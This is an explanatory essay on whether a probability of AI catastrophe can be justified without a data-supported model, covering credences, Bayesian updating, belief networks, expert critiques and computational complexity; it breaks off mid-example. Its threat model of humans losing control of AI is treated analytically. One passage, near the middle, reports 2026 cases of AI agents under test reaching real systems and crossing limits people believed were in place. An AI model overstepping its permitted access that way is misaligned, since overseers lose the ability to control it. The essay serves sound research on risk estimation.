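# Can a probability of AI catastrophe be justified without a data-supported model?

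## What does it mean to give a probability to something that has never happened?

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity. Informed people disagree greatly about how probable one is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that at the start of a 2023 project, the median probability was 0.001 among sceptics and 0.25 among people worried about AI. Those probabilities were for a narrower definition of catastrophe, which covered only human extinction by 2100 or a collapse beginning before then that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

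People who work on AI risk often call such a number p(doom). No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can count past cases, and nobody has a tested model of how one would come about, like the models meteorologists use to forecast rain. To judge whether anyone can justify a probability without either, we first need to know what someone who gives a probability of 0.001 or 0.25 is claiming.

The mathematics of probability doesn't settle what it means to give a probability to something that has never happened. Andrei Kolmogorov set out the standard rules in 1933: no probability is below zero, a certainty has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their separate probabilities. Anyone can use these rules to compute new probabilities from given ones, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*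 (2002) notes, they fix almost nothing about the probabilities one starts from. Choosing those requires a view of what a probability is.

### Frequencies and credences

The claim that a coin has probability 0.5 of landing heads can be read in two ways. On the frequency reading, it means that half of the tosses come up heads, either among actual tosses or in a hypothetical endless series. On the other reading, it describes how confident a person is that the coin will land heads. Philosophers call that degree of confidence a credence, or a subjective probability. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction between physical probability, which is a property of the world, and personal probability, which is a property of the person who holds it. It adds that measuring a personal probability does not require repeated trials.

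Defining probability as frequency causes problems when there is only one trial. If a fair coin is tossed once, its frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, and if it is never tossed, it has no frequency of heads. Elections and wars raise the same difficulty, since each happens only once. Richard von Mises, who worked out one of the most careful versions of the frequency theory, accepted the consequence. The "probability of death" of a single person, he wrote, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, 0.001 and 0.25 are both meaningless when they refer to a single event such as this century's encounter with advanced AI, so the two groups are not disagreeing.

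The frequency reading could be applied to an unprecedented event by counting similar events, but every event belongs to many classes, and the probability depends on which one is used. A man's chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is counted as a male, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor, and he can't tell from the tallies which class to use. Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar among the forecasters they studied. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a cleverer species, arrived on their continent. Both are real historical patterns, and they lead to very different probabilities.

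On the propensity view, a single physical set-up can have a tendency of a certain strength to produce an outcome. The present state of the world may have such a tendency towards AI catastrophe, but no instrument measures it, and any figure a person gives for it is their estimate, held with more or less confidence. Only the credence reading therefore applies directly to the numbers people state, so from here on a probability of AI catastrophe means somebody's credence unless otherwise specified.

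The traditional way to put a number on a person's confidence uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens. If a person would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket for $25, her credence in that event is 0.25. This method has a weakness when the event is the end of the world, because no one could collect the winnings. A common repair is to ask only what price she would regard as fair, without making her place the bet. The number then summarizes her attitude, and it can be meaningful without being a good estimate.

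### What coherence requires

Credences should at least obey the rules of probability, a property called coherence. The best-known argument for coherence again uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a woman who has credence 0.75 that a claim is true and credence 0.30 that it is false. These add up to 1.05, when they should add up to 1. Given her credences, $75 is an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 is an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105. Exactly one ticket will pay $100, so she loses $5 whether the claim is true or false.

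Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Anyone with incoherent credences is open to a sure loss. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can build a Dutch book against a person whose credences are coherent. Without this result, the argument would give no reason to prefer coherent credences, because they might also expose a person to a sure loss.

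The objection that this is a point about money seems fair, since someone who hates gambling can refuse both tickets and keep her credences. The philosopher James M. Joyce gave a second argument that doesn't involve bets. We can score a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure how far a person's credences are from those values, for example by adding up the squared distances. The woman with 0.75 and 0.30 gets an error of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. If she had lowered both credences by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, her errors would have been about 0.1513 and 1.0513. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in either case, and Joyce showed that an incoherent person can always make this kind of improvement, for a whole family of distance measures.

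There are good reasons to want coherence, but it is a very weak requirement. A sceptic who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and its absence 0.999 is coherent, and so is a worried person who gives them 0.25 and 0.75. On the most permissive view, which allows any coherent starting point, even a person who is certain that some particular sentence rules the universe has done nothing wrong.

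### How evidence moves a credence

If coherence can't choose between the two groups, perhaps evidence can. The rule for taking account of evidence is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

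where the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the new odds. On the right stand the old odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. (To derive the formula, write out Bayes' theorem for $H$ and for not-$H$ and divide one by the other. The overall probability of the evidence cancels.)

Suppose both groups learn of an incident and agree that it was ten times as probable if the world is headed for AI catastrophe as it would be otherwise. The worried person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, a credence of 0.77. The sceptic's go from 1:999 to 10:999, a credence of about 0.01. Suppose more evidence then arrives, and each piece is again ten times as probable if the world is headed for catastrophe as it would be otherwise, given the earlier evidence.

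| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic's credence | Worried person's credence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.9997 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.999997 | 0.001 |

The two people's probabilities end up close together because the starting odds enter the calculation once, while every new piece of evidence multiplies the result. With enough evidence on one side, the starting odds hardly matter. Evidence against catastrophe would have brought the two together faster. A single piece with a likelihood ratio of one tenth takes the worried person down to 0.03 and the sceptic to 0.0001. The usual claim that evidence brings people together leaves out the middle of the table, where two reasonable people see the same facts and agree on what they mean, yet their probabilities move further apart.

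Convergence also depends on several conditions. Neither person can start at exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying odds of zero always gives zero. They must interpret the evidence in roughly the same way, which coherence doesn't guarantee, because likelihood ratios are themselves ratios of credences. A coherent person can see a hundred ravens, all black, and become less confident that the next one will be black. The two people must also keep getting new evidence. Mathematicians have proved theorems on the merging of opinions, which show that coherent people who meet certain starting conditions must be certain that their credences will converge as shared evidence accumulates indefinitely. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the long run in these theorems may be too long to be useful.

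That worry is acute for AI catastrophe, because only the catastrophe itself would settle the matter in favour of the worried group, and few people would survive to update their probabilities. The two groups had only arguments and some early signs to go on. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability was 0.20 and the other group's was 0.0012.

### Three claims in a chain

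Most people who estimate a probability of catastrophe break the question into steps, and a belief network (or Bayesian network) is the standard way of writing those steps down. It is a diagram of claims joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from one claim to another that it directly influences, and following the arrows never leads back to the same claim. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (2013) defines the term similarly.

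Here is a network with three claims in a row. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Probability if the previous claim is true | Probability if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds highly capable autonomous AI | 0.6 (no previous claim) | – |
| People lose control of it | 0.2 | 0 |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.3 | 0 |

The zeros express an assumption that each later claim is impossible without the one before it. Catastrophe therefore requires all three, and its probability is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. The same tables give the probability of every other way things could go:

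- nobody builds the AI: 0.4
- somebody builds it and people keep control: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- people lose control but no catastrophe follows: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084

Together with the 0.036, these add up to 1. This holds for belief networks in general. The tables determine a single probability for every complete combination of true and false claims, which is found by multiplying together the probability of each claim given its direct causes. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* derives this step from the chain rule of probability.

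Choosing which arrows to draw and which probabilities to set to zero is as much a judgement as choosing the 0.2 or the 0.3. The zeros rule out, for instance, a catastrophe in which people keep full control of an AI and use it to kill everyone else. Changing the last zero to 0.01 raises the probability of catastrophe by almost a quarter, from 0.036 to 0.0448, because the chain gives a probability of 0.88 to worlds where nobody loses control.

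A chain also makes a factor of 250 look less mysterious. Both of the groups that Rosenberg and colleagues recruited thought it very probable that by 2100 AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 0.90 for the sceptics and 0.88 for the concerned. Put about 0.9 in the first row. Someone who then gives each of the two later steps one chance in thirty gets 0.001, and someone who gives each of them slightly better than even odds gets 0.25. (The participants did not report these splits; they only illustrate how disagreements multiply.)

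The multiplication is equally valid whether the 0.6 comes from a thousand experiments, a survey or a guess, so it is no evidence that the inputs are right. It does require the probabilities to be consistent with each other. Someone who accepts the three numbers and the zeros but also gives catastrophe a probability of 0.10 is incoherent and has to revise at least one of these probabilities.

The older and more familiar of two separate questions is what justifies the inputs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that there is little empirical evidence on which to assess catastrophic risks from AI, and that experts often fall back on best guesses. We therefore need to know whether a best guess can be good enough, and what would make it so. The other question is whether people can work out what their own beliefs imply. This takes a few seconds for three claims in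 a row, but a person has far more beliefs than that about AI, governments, companies and human nature. Those beliefs all bear on one another, and the calculation may be too large for any person or computer to finish. If so, it is unclear in what sense the person ought to be coherent at all.

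## Does a probability need data behind it?

The probability of 0.036 in the three-claim chain came from made-up inputs. Better inputs need support, most obviously from data. No threat to the whole of humanity has a record of past cases to count, yet few people object when astronomers estimate the probability that an asteroid will end civilization. So the lack of a precedent can't be the only problem with probabilities of AI catastrophe. Astronomers have a data-supported model. Such a model describes how causes lead to an outcome, and its structure and numbers have been fitted to observations or tested against them.

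### Asteroids, climate change, nuclear war and AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe how the asteroid estimate works. Records of thousands of small impacts show how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Astronomers extend that pattern to impacts too large and rare to have been observed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that instruments record 1,000 impacts a century above a certain energy, 100 above ten times that energy and 10 above a hundred times that energy. If the pattern continues, an impact above ten million times that energy happens about once in a million years. Researchers combine measurements from nuclear weapons tests with assumptions from physics to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has data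 on whether the resulting famine would kill everyone. The extrapolation from small impacts to large ones is believable mainly because both obey the same physics.

Data support much, but not all, of the causal chain from emissions to climate catastrophe. Physicists have measured how carbon dioxide traps heat, and modellers have tested their models against decades of recorded temperatures. They still disagree about the small probability that a given amount of carbon dioxide causes far more warming than the central estimate, and a catastrophe would involve warming in that range. Observations also provide little evidence about how farming and governments would cope with such warming, and future emissions depend on political decisions.

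The philosopher David Kinney contrasts AI with climate change. His main argument is about how hard it is to compute what one's own beliefs imply, but he allows that a narrow set of models with data behind them can escape the problem. He grants that nobody can predict the climate in fine detail a century ahead. But many well-defined climate models, each with data behind it, all give extremely harmful change a positive probability. He finds it much less plausible that anyone has such a model of a catastrophe caused by AI. The contrast is real, but the outcomes being compared aren't equally severe. Climate change could be extremely harmful without killing or permanently disempowering most of humanity, and climate models are less informative about an outcome that extreme.

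Kinney also counts nuclear war among the well-supported risks, because the weapons exist and we know what they do. Ben Chugg, who studies statistics and is a critic of probabilities for events like these, puts it on the other side, because nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics. They are looking at different links. The United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945, and governments tested many more weapons afterwards, so data on the effects of a single explosion are plentiful. Data on how a nuclear war starts are very thin. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and we can learn surprisingly little from that. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.92. If it were 1 in 100 each year, the probability would be 0.44. The 81 years therefore favour the lower figure by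 a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Yet the lower figure implies a chance of about 10% over a century, and the higher one a chance of about 63%. (This treats the yearly chance as constant, which is generous to the data. If the chance changes with every new leader and weapon, the past tells us even less.)

The data we have on AI catastrophe mostly concern the early steps that could lead to one. Anyone can measure how an AI system performs on test problems, but nobody has observed people permanently losing control of one. Kinney's example of a number without a model is a 2016 survey that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in his book *The Precipice*. More than 300 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025, but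 their estimate gave that outcome a 90% chance, so it barely counts against them. Kinney adds that we don't know whether an AI able to threaten humanity is physically possible. This point is weaker than the rest of his case, because not knowing whether something is possible is a normal reason to give it a probability between 0 and 1.

| Threat | Links with substantial data | Links that rest mostly on judgement |
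|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | How often impacts of each size occur; how much dust a blast raises | Whether anyone survives the famine; whether people could deflect the asteroid |
| Climate catastrophe | How greenhouse gases warm the planet | The upper tail of warming; future emissions; how societies cope |
| Nuclear war | The number of weapons and the effects of each | How a war starts and escalates; how many people survive a large one |
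| AI catastrophe | What AI systems can do on tests | Whether people lose control for good; whether catastrophe follows |

AI also differs from asteroids and climate change in having no clear baseline without human precautions, as a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. Astronomers can ask how often asteroids would hit us if we did nothing, and climate scientists can ask what happens if nobody cuts emissions. But people build AI systems, so leaving out human action removes the risk altogether. Leaving out only the precautions doesn't give a clean baseline either, because making an AI do what its user wants is part of making a product that sells. Two people who give different probabilities may simply be assuming different amounts of precaution. A person can still give a credence that allows for whatever people will do, as she does when she forecasts an election,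 though she should say that she is doing so. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here therefore goes too far.

### Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability, and they consider all three inadequate for AI.

An inductive estimate comes from counting similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Its reliability depends on how closely the process behind the forecast event resembles the process behind the past ones. For a coin, past tosses are an excellent guide. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers an insurer counts, which insurers can tolerate. For political events, the choice of reference class is much less constrained. For AI catastrophe, people have tried the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths,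 and the animal extinctions that the concerned forecasters started from. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we can learn nothing from any of these about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That claim is too strong, given that they also describe the whole problem as a matter of degree, but these cases do seem too loosely related to AI to justify choosing between 0.001 and 0.25.

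A deductive estimate follows from a model that both sides trust. For example, Sherlock Holmes announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his man is exactly two in three. He has worked out that the suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. Asteroid estimates combine deduction with counting. For AI, several researchers have tried to derive the computing power that human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a human brain. Both that number and the assumption that AI would need a similar amount are open to doubt. More importantly, even a perfect answer would help us predict only the arrival of capable AI, not whether we could control it.

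That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good judgement must itself draw on past events or a model of some kind, even if the forecaster can't explain how, and that a subjective estimate only lets her skip the explanation. She can ask people to trust her record instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on ordinary questions carries over to AI catastrophe. They also examined the reasons participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and found that most speculated about how an AI might take over and did not use quantitative models. The high estimates among AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates among experienced forecasters.

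Their conclusion is only about what would convince a sceptic well enough to justify public policy. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. A person may hold a reasonable credence even if she cannot persuade anyone else to share it.

One of their arguments also applies more widely than they say. Forecasters have to allow for the chance that their model is wrong, and no model can supply that number, so even a forecaster with a good model of AI risk would be partly guessing. The same is true for asteroids. If an impact of a certain size happens once in 100 million years, its probability in a given century is about one in a million. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that this calculation contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the real probability is one in a thousand. That possibility adds 0.001 × 0.001, or another one in a million,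 which roughly doubles the estimate. Astronomers can keep this addition small by checking their counts and their physics against new observations, but they can't eliminate it. Asteroid and AI estimates therefore differ in how much they depend on judgement.

### Should credences stand beside measurements?

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who hosts a podcast with Chugg, takes a stricter view. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he asks that a number be "somehow constrained by data (simulated or real)". Otherwise, he thinks, it measures only how confident the speaker feels. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he describes how people who lack a data set substitute their beliefs for measurements and calculate a result that looks just like one that came from data. He doesn't object to Bayes' rule, which he uses in his own research. He and Chugg also stress in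 *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast, that they aren't defending the frequency theory.

Masrani's example is again Ord, who starts from what he takes to be the expert community's view, a roughly one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines another expert who replies that the chance is 0.00001%. If expertise is all that supports the first number, it supports the second equally, and neither expert has given the other a reason to change their estimate. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg makes the same complaint about comparing such numbers with estimates based on data. If a charity evaluator estimates from collected data how many lives a programme saves, a critic can find a conflicting study and force the evaluator to revise the figure. If one person believes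 that AI safety work reduces the risk of extinction by 5%, and another believes the reduction is a tiny fraction of that, there is no study to settle the disagreement. But writers use the same notation for both kinds of number and put them side by side. Ord's book, for instance, lists a probability of about one in ten for an AI catastrophe alongside much smaller ones for natural disasters.

Masrani also argues from principle, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. He extends this to probabilities, because assigning them to future events would mean spreading them over possibilities we can't yet describe. He exempts events that don't depend on new knowledge, such as volcanic eruptions, and conditional predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow". The extension to probabilities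 seems wrong, because an insurer can estimate how many of today's forty-year-olds will reach eighty without knowing which drugs chemists will invent. She needs a probability only for the broad outcome and doesn't have to list the discoveries. The argument would also rule out an unconditional probability that an asteroid will kill us, since that depends on whether engineers learn to deflect one. It does give a good reason for wide uncertainty about AI, where much of what matters is still undiscovered.

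The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities that don't come from a data-supported model in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and a completely unknown process whose outcomes are sorted into "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 0.5 in each case, although you know far more about the fair coin. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and was never meant to show how much somebody knows, which people can ask about separately. He accepts that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about a Mars landing, which are more lightly held than a weather forecast. But he thinks a probability is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

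We can make "lightly held" exact. Suppose the suspect coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two biases are equally probable. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one toss that lands heads, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same toss leaves the probability for the fair coin at 0.5. So the amount of knowledge behind a credence affects how far the next piece of evidence would move it. This partly answers Masrani and Chugg, because a person can assign 0.5 to both coins and still treat them differently. But she has to report more than the 0.5, and people who state a probability of AI catastrophe often give only the number.

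Alexander is less convincing when he writes that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, because the answer depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. If they treat extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither as equally likely, the probability of a catastrophe is two thirds. This hardly affects his main point, which is that nearly everyone rejects 50% and so shows that they know something, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

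In another argument, which Masrani quotes, Alexander imagines a President who learns that a flying saucer is about to land. No statistical model covers this, but the President will still alert the military and not the banana plantations. Alexander takes this to show that the President thinks an attack is more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani denies that any probability is involved. In his view, the President thinks up options, criticizes them, asks his advisers to do the same, and chooses the option that best survives this criticism.

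That is probably a fair description of how people decide, but people often criticize an option as unlikely to help, which is already a comparison of probabilities. Alexander's argument can't establish a particular number. Suppose an alert costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the visitors attacked. If the President weighs costs against expected benefits, he should order the alert whenever he thinks the probability of an attack is above 0.001. We learn from the order only that his estimate is above that threshold, and it could be 0.002 or 0.9.

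Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, asked Masrani and Chugg whether they would stake $10 to win $1,000 on either side of an American presidential election. They said they would, which implies a probability above 10/1,010, or about 1%, for a person who cares only about average winnings. Chugg agreed that if Shapira kept reducing the $1,000, he would at some point refuse. Under the betting definition, that point more or less determines his credence. Chugg still maintained that this is a very different quantity from one that a statistician calculates from a well-defined data set. Masrani was happy to rate the strength of a belief on a scale of one to ten and objected only to calling the rating a probability.

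The difference between a probability and a rating matters because only probabilities can be multiplied. If the 0.2 for losing control is just a rating, then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 is meaningless. Anyone who multiplies these estimates has to treat each one as a probability and be willing to act on what they imply together.

Shapira also defended comparing the two kinds of number. He said he couldn't tell whether the chance of a nuclear war in the next century was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident it was more than ten times the chance of a large asteroid impact. If the chance of the impact is one in a million, he is right as long as the chance of nuclear war is above one in 100,000. A badly supported number can be compared with a well-supported one when the gap between them is larger than any plausible error. People disagree about whether the gap is that large for AI. Even the sceptics in the 2023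 project, with their median of 0.001, put the chance of AI catastrophe at a thousand times that of the asteroid impact. Someone who shared the credence of Masrani's imaginary expert would put it below that of the impact.

Chugg concedes that data-backed estimates and credences differ in degree. He thinks that each step away from data makes a number more arbitrary and that our scepticism should rise to match. Shapira and Alexander could accept both points. They and Chugg still disagree about how far from data a number can get before it is better to leave it out.

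### A first operation

Surgery offers a way to test this, because every operation has a first patient. Suppose a surgeon is about to transplant an organ that nobody has ever transplanted into a human being, and the patient asks for her chance of being alive in a month. No one has a frequency for this. Here is how the surgeon might answer, with invented numbers:

- From thousands of other operations on people as ill as she is, he puts her chance of surviving the surgery itself at 0.97.
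- The new organ worked in 18 of 20 animals, so he puts the chance that it works in her at 0.9.
- Whether her body will tolerate it for a month he has to judge from experience with other organs, and he thinks the chance is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8.

Multiplying gives a probability between 0.44 and 0.70. If the patient would almost certainly die within the month without surgery, she should accept it. If she would have a 0.55 chance of surviving the month without it, the choice depends on the link estimated by judgment, and she can see that it does. A rule that forbade probabilities without past cases of the same event would forbid this estimate and leave her worse off. The estimate seems to meet Masrani's own condition, since data constrain two of its links and related cases guide the third.

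He and Chugg are right about something else, though. The hospital would mislead people if it printed "57%" for this operation in the same leaflet as the survival rate for removing an appendix, without distinguishing the two. The 57% is the middle of a range that one surgeon partly guessed, and the outcomes of the first few patients could easily move it to 20%.

The reasons for taking the surgeon's estimate seriously don't carry over well to AI. He can compare the weakest link in his estimate with similar cases, because other transplanted organs meet much the same immune system. He will also operate on more patients, and after ten operations his guess will matter much less than the results. Someone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe has no comparable cases for the last two links and will get no series of trials. The surgeon's example therefore counts against banning such estimates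 but does little to support any particular probability of AI catastrophe.

### How far the data now reach

Since 2025, researchers have built several quantitative models of narrower harms, in which people misuse AI for crime or terrorism. SaferAI, a research organization, has used cyberattacks as its main example. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addressed the central problem of how to turn an AI system's test scores into an amount of risk. Later that year, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) set out a general method for joining scenarios to numerical estimates, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applied it.

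The researchers choose representative attack scenarios, since they can't model every possible attack. SaferAI explains in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that each scenario has three types of factor: how often somebody starts such an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much harm it does. The researchers break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then estimate every factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, drawing on reports about current threats, past cases and expert review, and record the result as a belief network. Next they estimate how much AI changes each factor, based on how AI systems perform on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking tasks. To translate the scores into changes in the factors, they use a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one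 another's answers, and revise their own.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows which parts of the estimate come from data. Suppose that without AI there are 2,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 2,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 2%, the damage triples to $60 million. The $20 million rests largely on records, although victims don't report every attack. The benchmark scores are also measured, but experts have to judge whether solving more hacking tasks would double the success rate, so the tripling depends on their judgement. Giving each factor a range instead of a single value makes it possible to estimate the probability that a year's damage exceeds a given sum, which is how SaferAI presents its results.

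In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI says that relying on only two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and that some experts thought the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the step they were supposed to estimate. It is working on richer evidence, including exercises on simulated networks and the study of transcripts. Experts who disagree about the total can already use the diagram to find which factor they disagree on.

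Other models have a similar mix. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert estimates and reference classes in a simple model of biological attacks. Its conclusion depends on an assumption about how AI affects what science and engineering undergraduates can do. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers programs that spread by themselves between computers, and warns that all its estimates are highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

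Astronomers estimate the chance of a catastrophic impact by fitting a curve to many small impacts and extending it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, researchers could do the same for AI only if similar processes produce the small harms and the large ones. In a fraud, a person uses AI as a tool, and police, banks and software companies can still respond. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems act against the people in charge and those responses fail. A very large misuse of AI could perhaps cause a catastrophe through the same process as fraud, but data on more frauds would add very little to an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI.

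Events in 2026 came closer to the middle of the chain. AI agents under test reached real systems outside the tests. Anthropic disclosed such cases involving its own models in July, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August on a case involving OpenAI's agents. In these cases, AI systems crossed limits that people believed were in place. Forecasters previously had to rely much more on argument to support the claim that AI systems do this. The cases don't yet give a frequency, because that also requires the number of comparable tests in which nothing of the kind happened. The evidence for a lasting loss of control is weaker still, because people were still in charge and so could investigate the incidents and publish reports on them.

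Splitting the second link of the three-claim chain in two shows how much such evidence could change the total. Suppose the 0.2 for losing control is a 0.8 probability that agents get past their limits somewhere important, multiplied by a 0.25 probability that people then fail to regain control. (These numbers are invented, like the rest.) If the incidents made someone certain of the first part, the 0.2 would rise to 0.25 and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.036 to 0.045. A sceptic who accepts the incident reports but thinks people would fail to regain control only once in a thousand times would still get 0.6 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.3, or about 0.0002.

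## Is it too hard to compute what one's own beliefs imply?

A sceptic who thinks people would fail to regain control of AI only one time in a thousand can easily calculate the rest of her three-claim chain. But David Kinney argues that she may have no practical way to work out what all her beliefs together imply, even if each is reasonable. If he is right, a person who states a probability of AI catastrophe usually can't know whether it is consistent with her other beliefs.

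Kinney makes the argument in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to help others. He aims it at the longtermists among them, who think protecting the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now.

### The premises

Kinney starts from three premises:

- *Prevent Possible Harms.* If an event might happen, there is some amount of harm so great that we ought to take costly steps now to make the event less likely or less damaging.
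- *Don't Prevent Impossible Harms.* If an event will not happen, no amount of harm would justify such steps. It would be terrible if Venus left its orbit and hit the Earth, but it isn't going to, so nobody should spend money on preventing it.
- *No Efficient Algorithm.* There may be no efficient procedure that takes a theory of how events are related, along with any very harmful event, and correctly answers whether the event could happen according to that theory.

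Anyone who wants to prevent possible harms without wasting effort on impossible ones has to tell them apart. Kinney concludes that if no efficient procedure can do that, longtermism may not be able to guide our actions.

Kinney's conclusion depends on one more assumption, which he states openly. He assumes that advice meant to guide action in general must let us find out efficiently what it recommends in any given case. This seems too demanding. "Remove the growth if it is malignant" is good advice for a surgeon, even though some growths remain ambiguous after every test, because it guides her in all the other cases. So Kinney would have to show that AI catastrophe is one of the harms that are hard to classify, not just that such harms exist.

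He claims that the computation is intractable, meaning that it would take too long, not that it is uncomputable, meaning that no program could give the answer in every case. A computer can always find the probability of an event in a finite belief network by listing every combination of true and false claims and adding up the probabilities of those in which the event happens. Twenty claims have about a million combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly. A hundred claims have about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years.

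Faster methods exist for many networks. Whether a fast method exists for all of them depends on the unproven conjecture that P does not equal NP. Kinney's conclusion also depends on this conjecture.

### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can always solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call such a program efficient. Kinney compares it to reading, where an 800-page book may take two or three times as long as a 400-page one, but not a hundred times as long. If the time doubled with every extra page, the longer book would take 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long.

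NP is the class of problems for which a program can efficiently check a "yes" answer, given a suitable hint. For example, do any of the numbers −14, −9, 3, 6 and 20 add up to zero? Given the hint "−9, 3 and 6", anyone can confirm that the answer is yes. Finding the hint is easy with five numbers, but nobody knows a method that is efficient for every long list of large numbers. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem efficiently doesn't need the hint.

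A problem is NP-hard if an efficient program for it would give us an efficient program for every problem in NP. Nobody has ever found such a program, and most specialists believe that none exists, which is the same as believing that P does not equal NP. There is a prize of $1 million for settling the matter. Kinney admits that his only evidence for the conjecture is expert opinion, the kind of evidence he tells other people to distrust. (The experts do at least have decades of failed attempts to go on.)

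### Turning a logic puzzle into a belief network

Kinney relies on Cooper's (1990) proof, in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, that it is NP-hard to tell whether a claim in a belief network has a probability above zero. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a belief network can encode a satisfiability problem. Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether a set of conditions on true-or-false claims can all hold at once.

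A small example shows how. Toss three fair coins to decide whether the claims *a*, *b* and *c* are true, and consider three conditions: "*a* or *b*", "not-*a* or *b*", and "not-*b* or *c*". ("Or" includes the case where both parts are true.) In the network, arrows run from each coin to the conditions that mention it. The tables for the conditions contain only zeros and ones, since the coins settle whether each condition holds. Arrows then run from the conditions to a final claim, "all true", which is true if every condition holds. There are eight equally probable ways for the coins to land:

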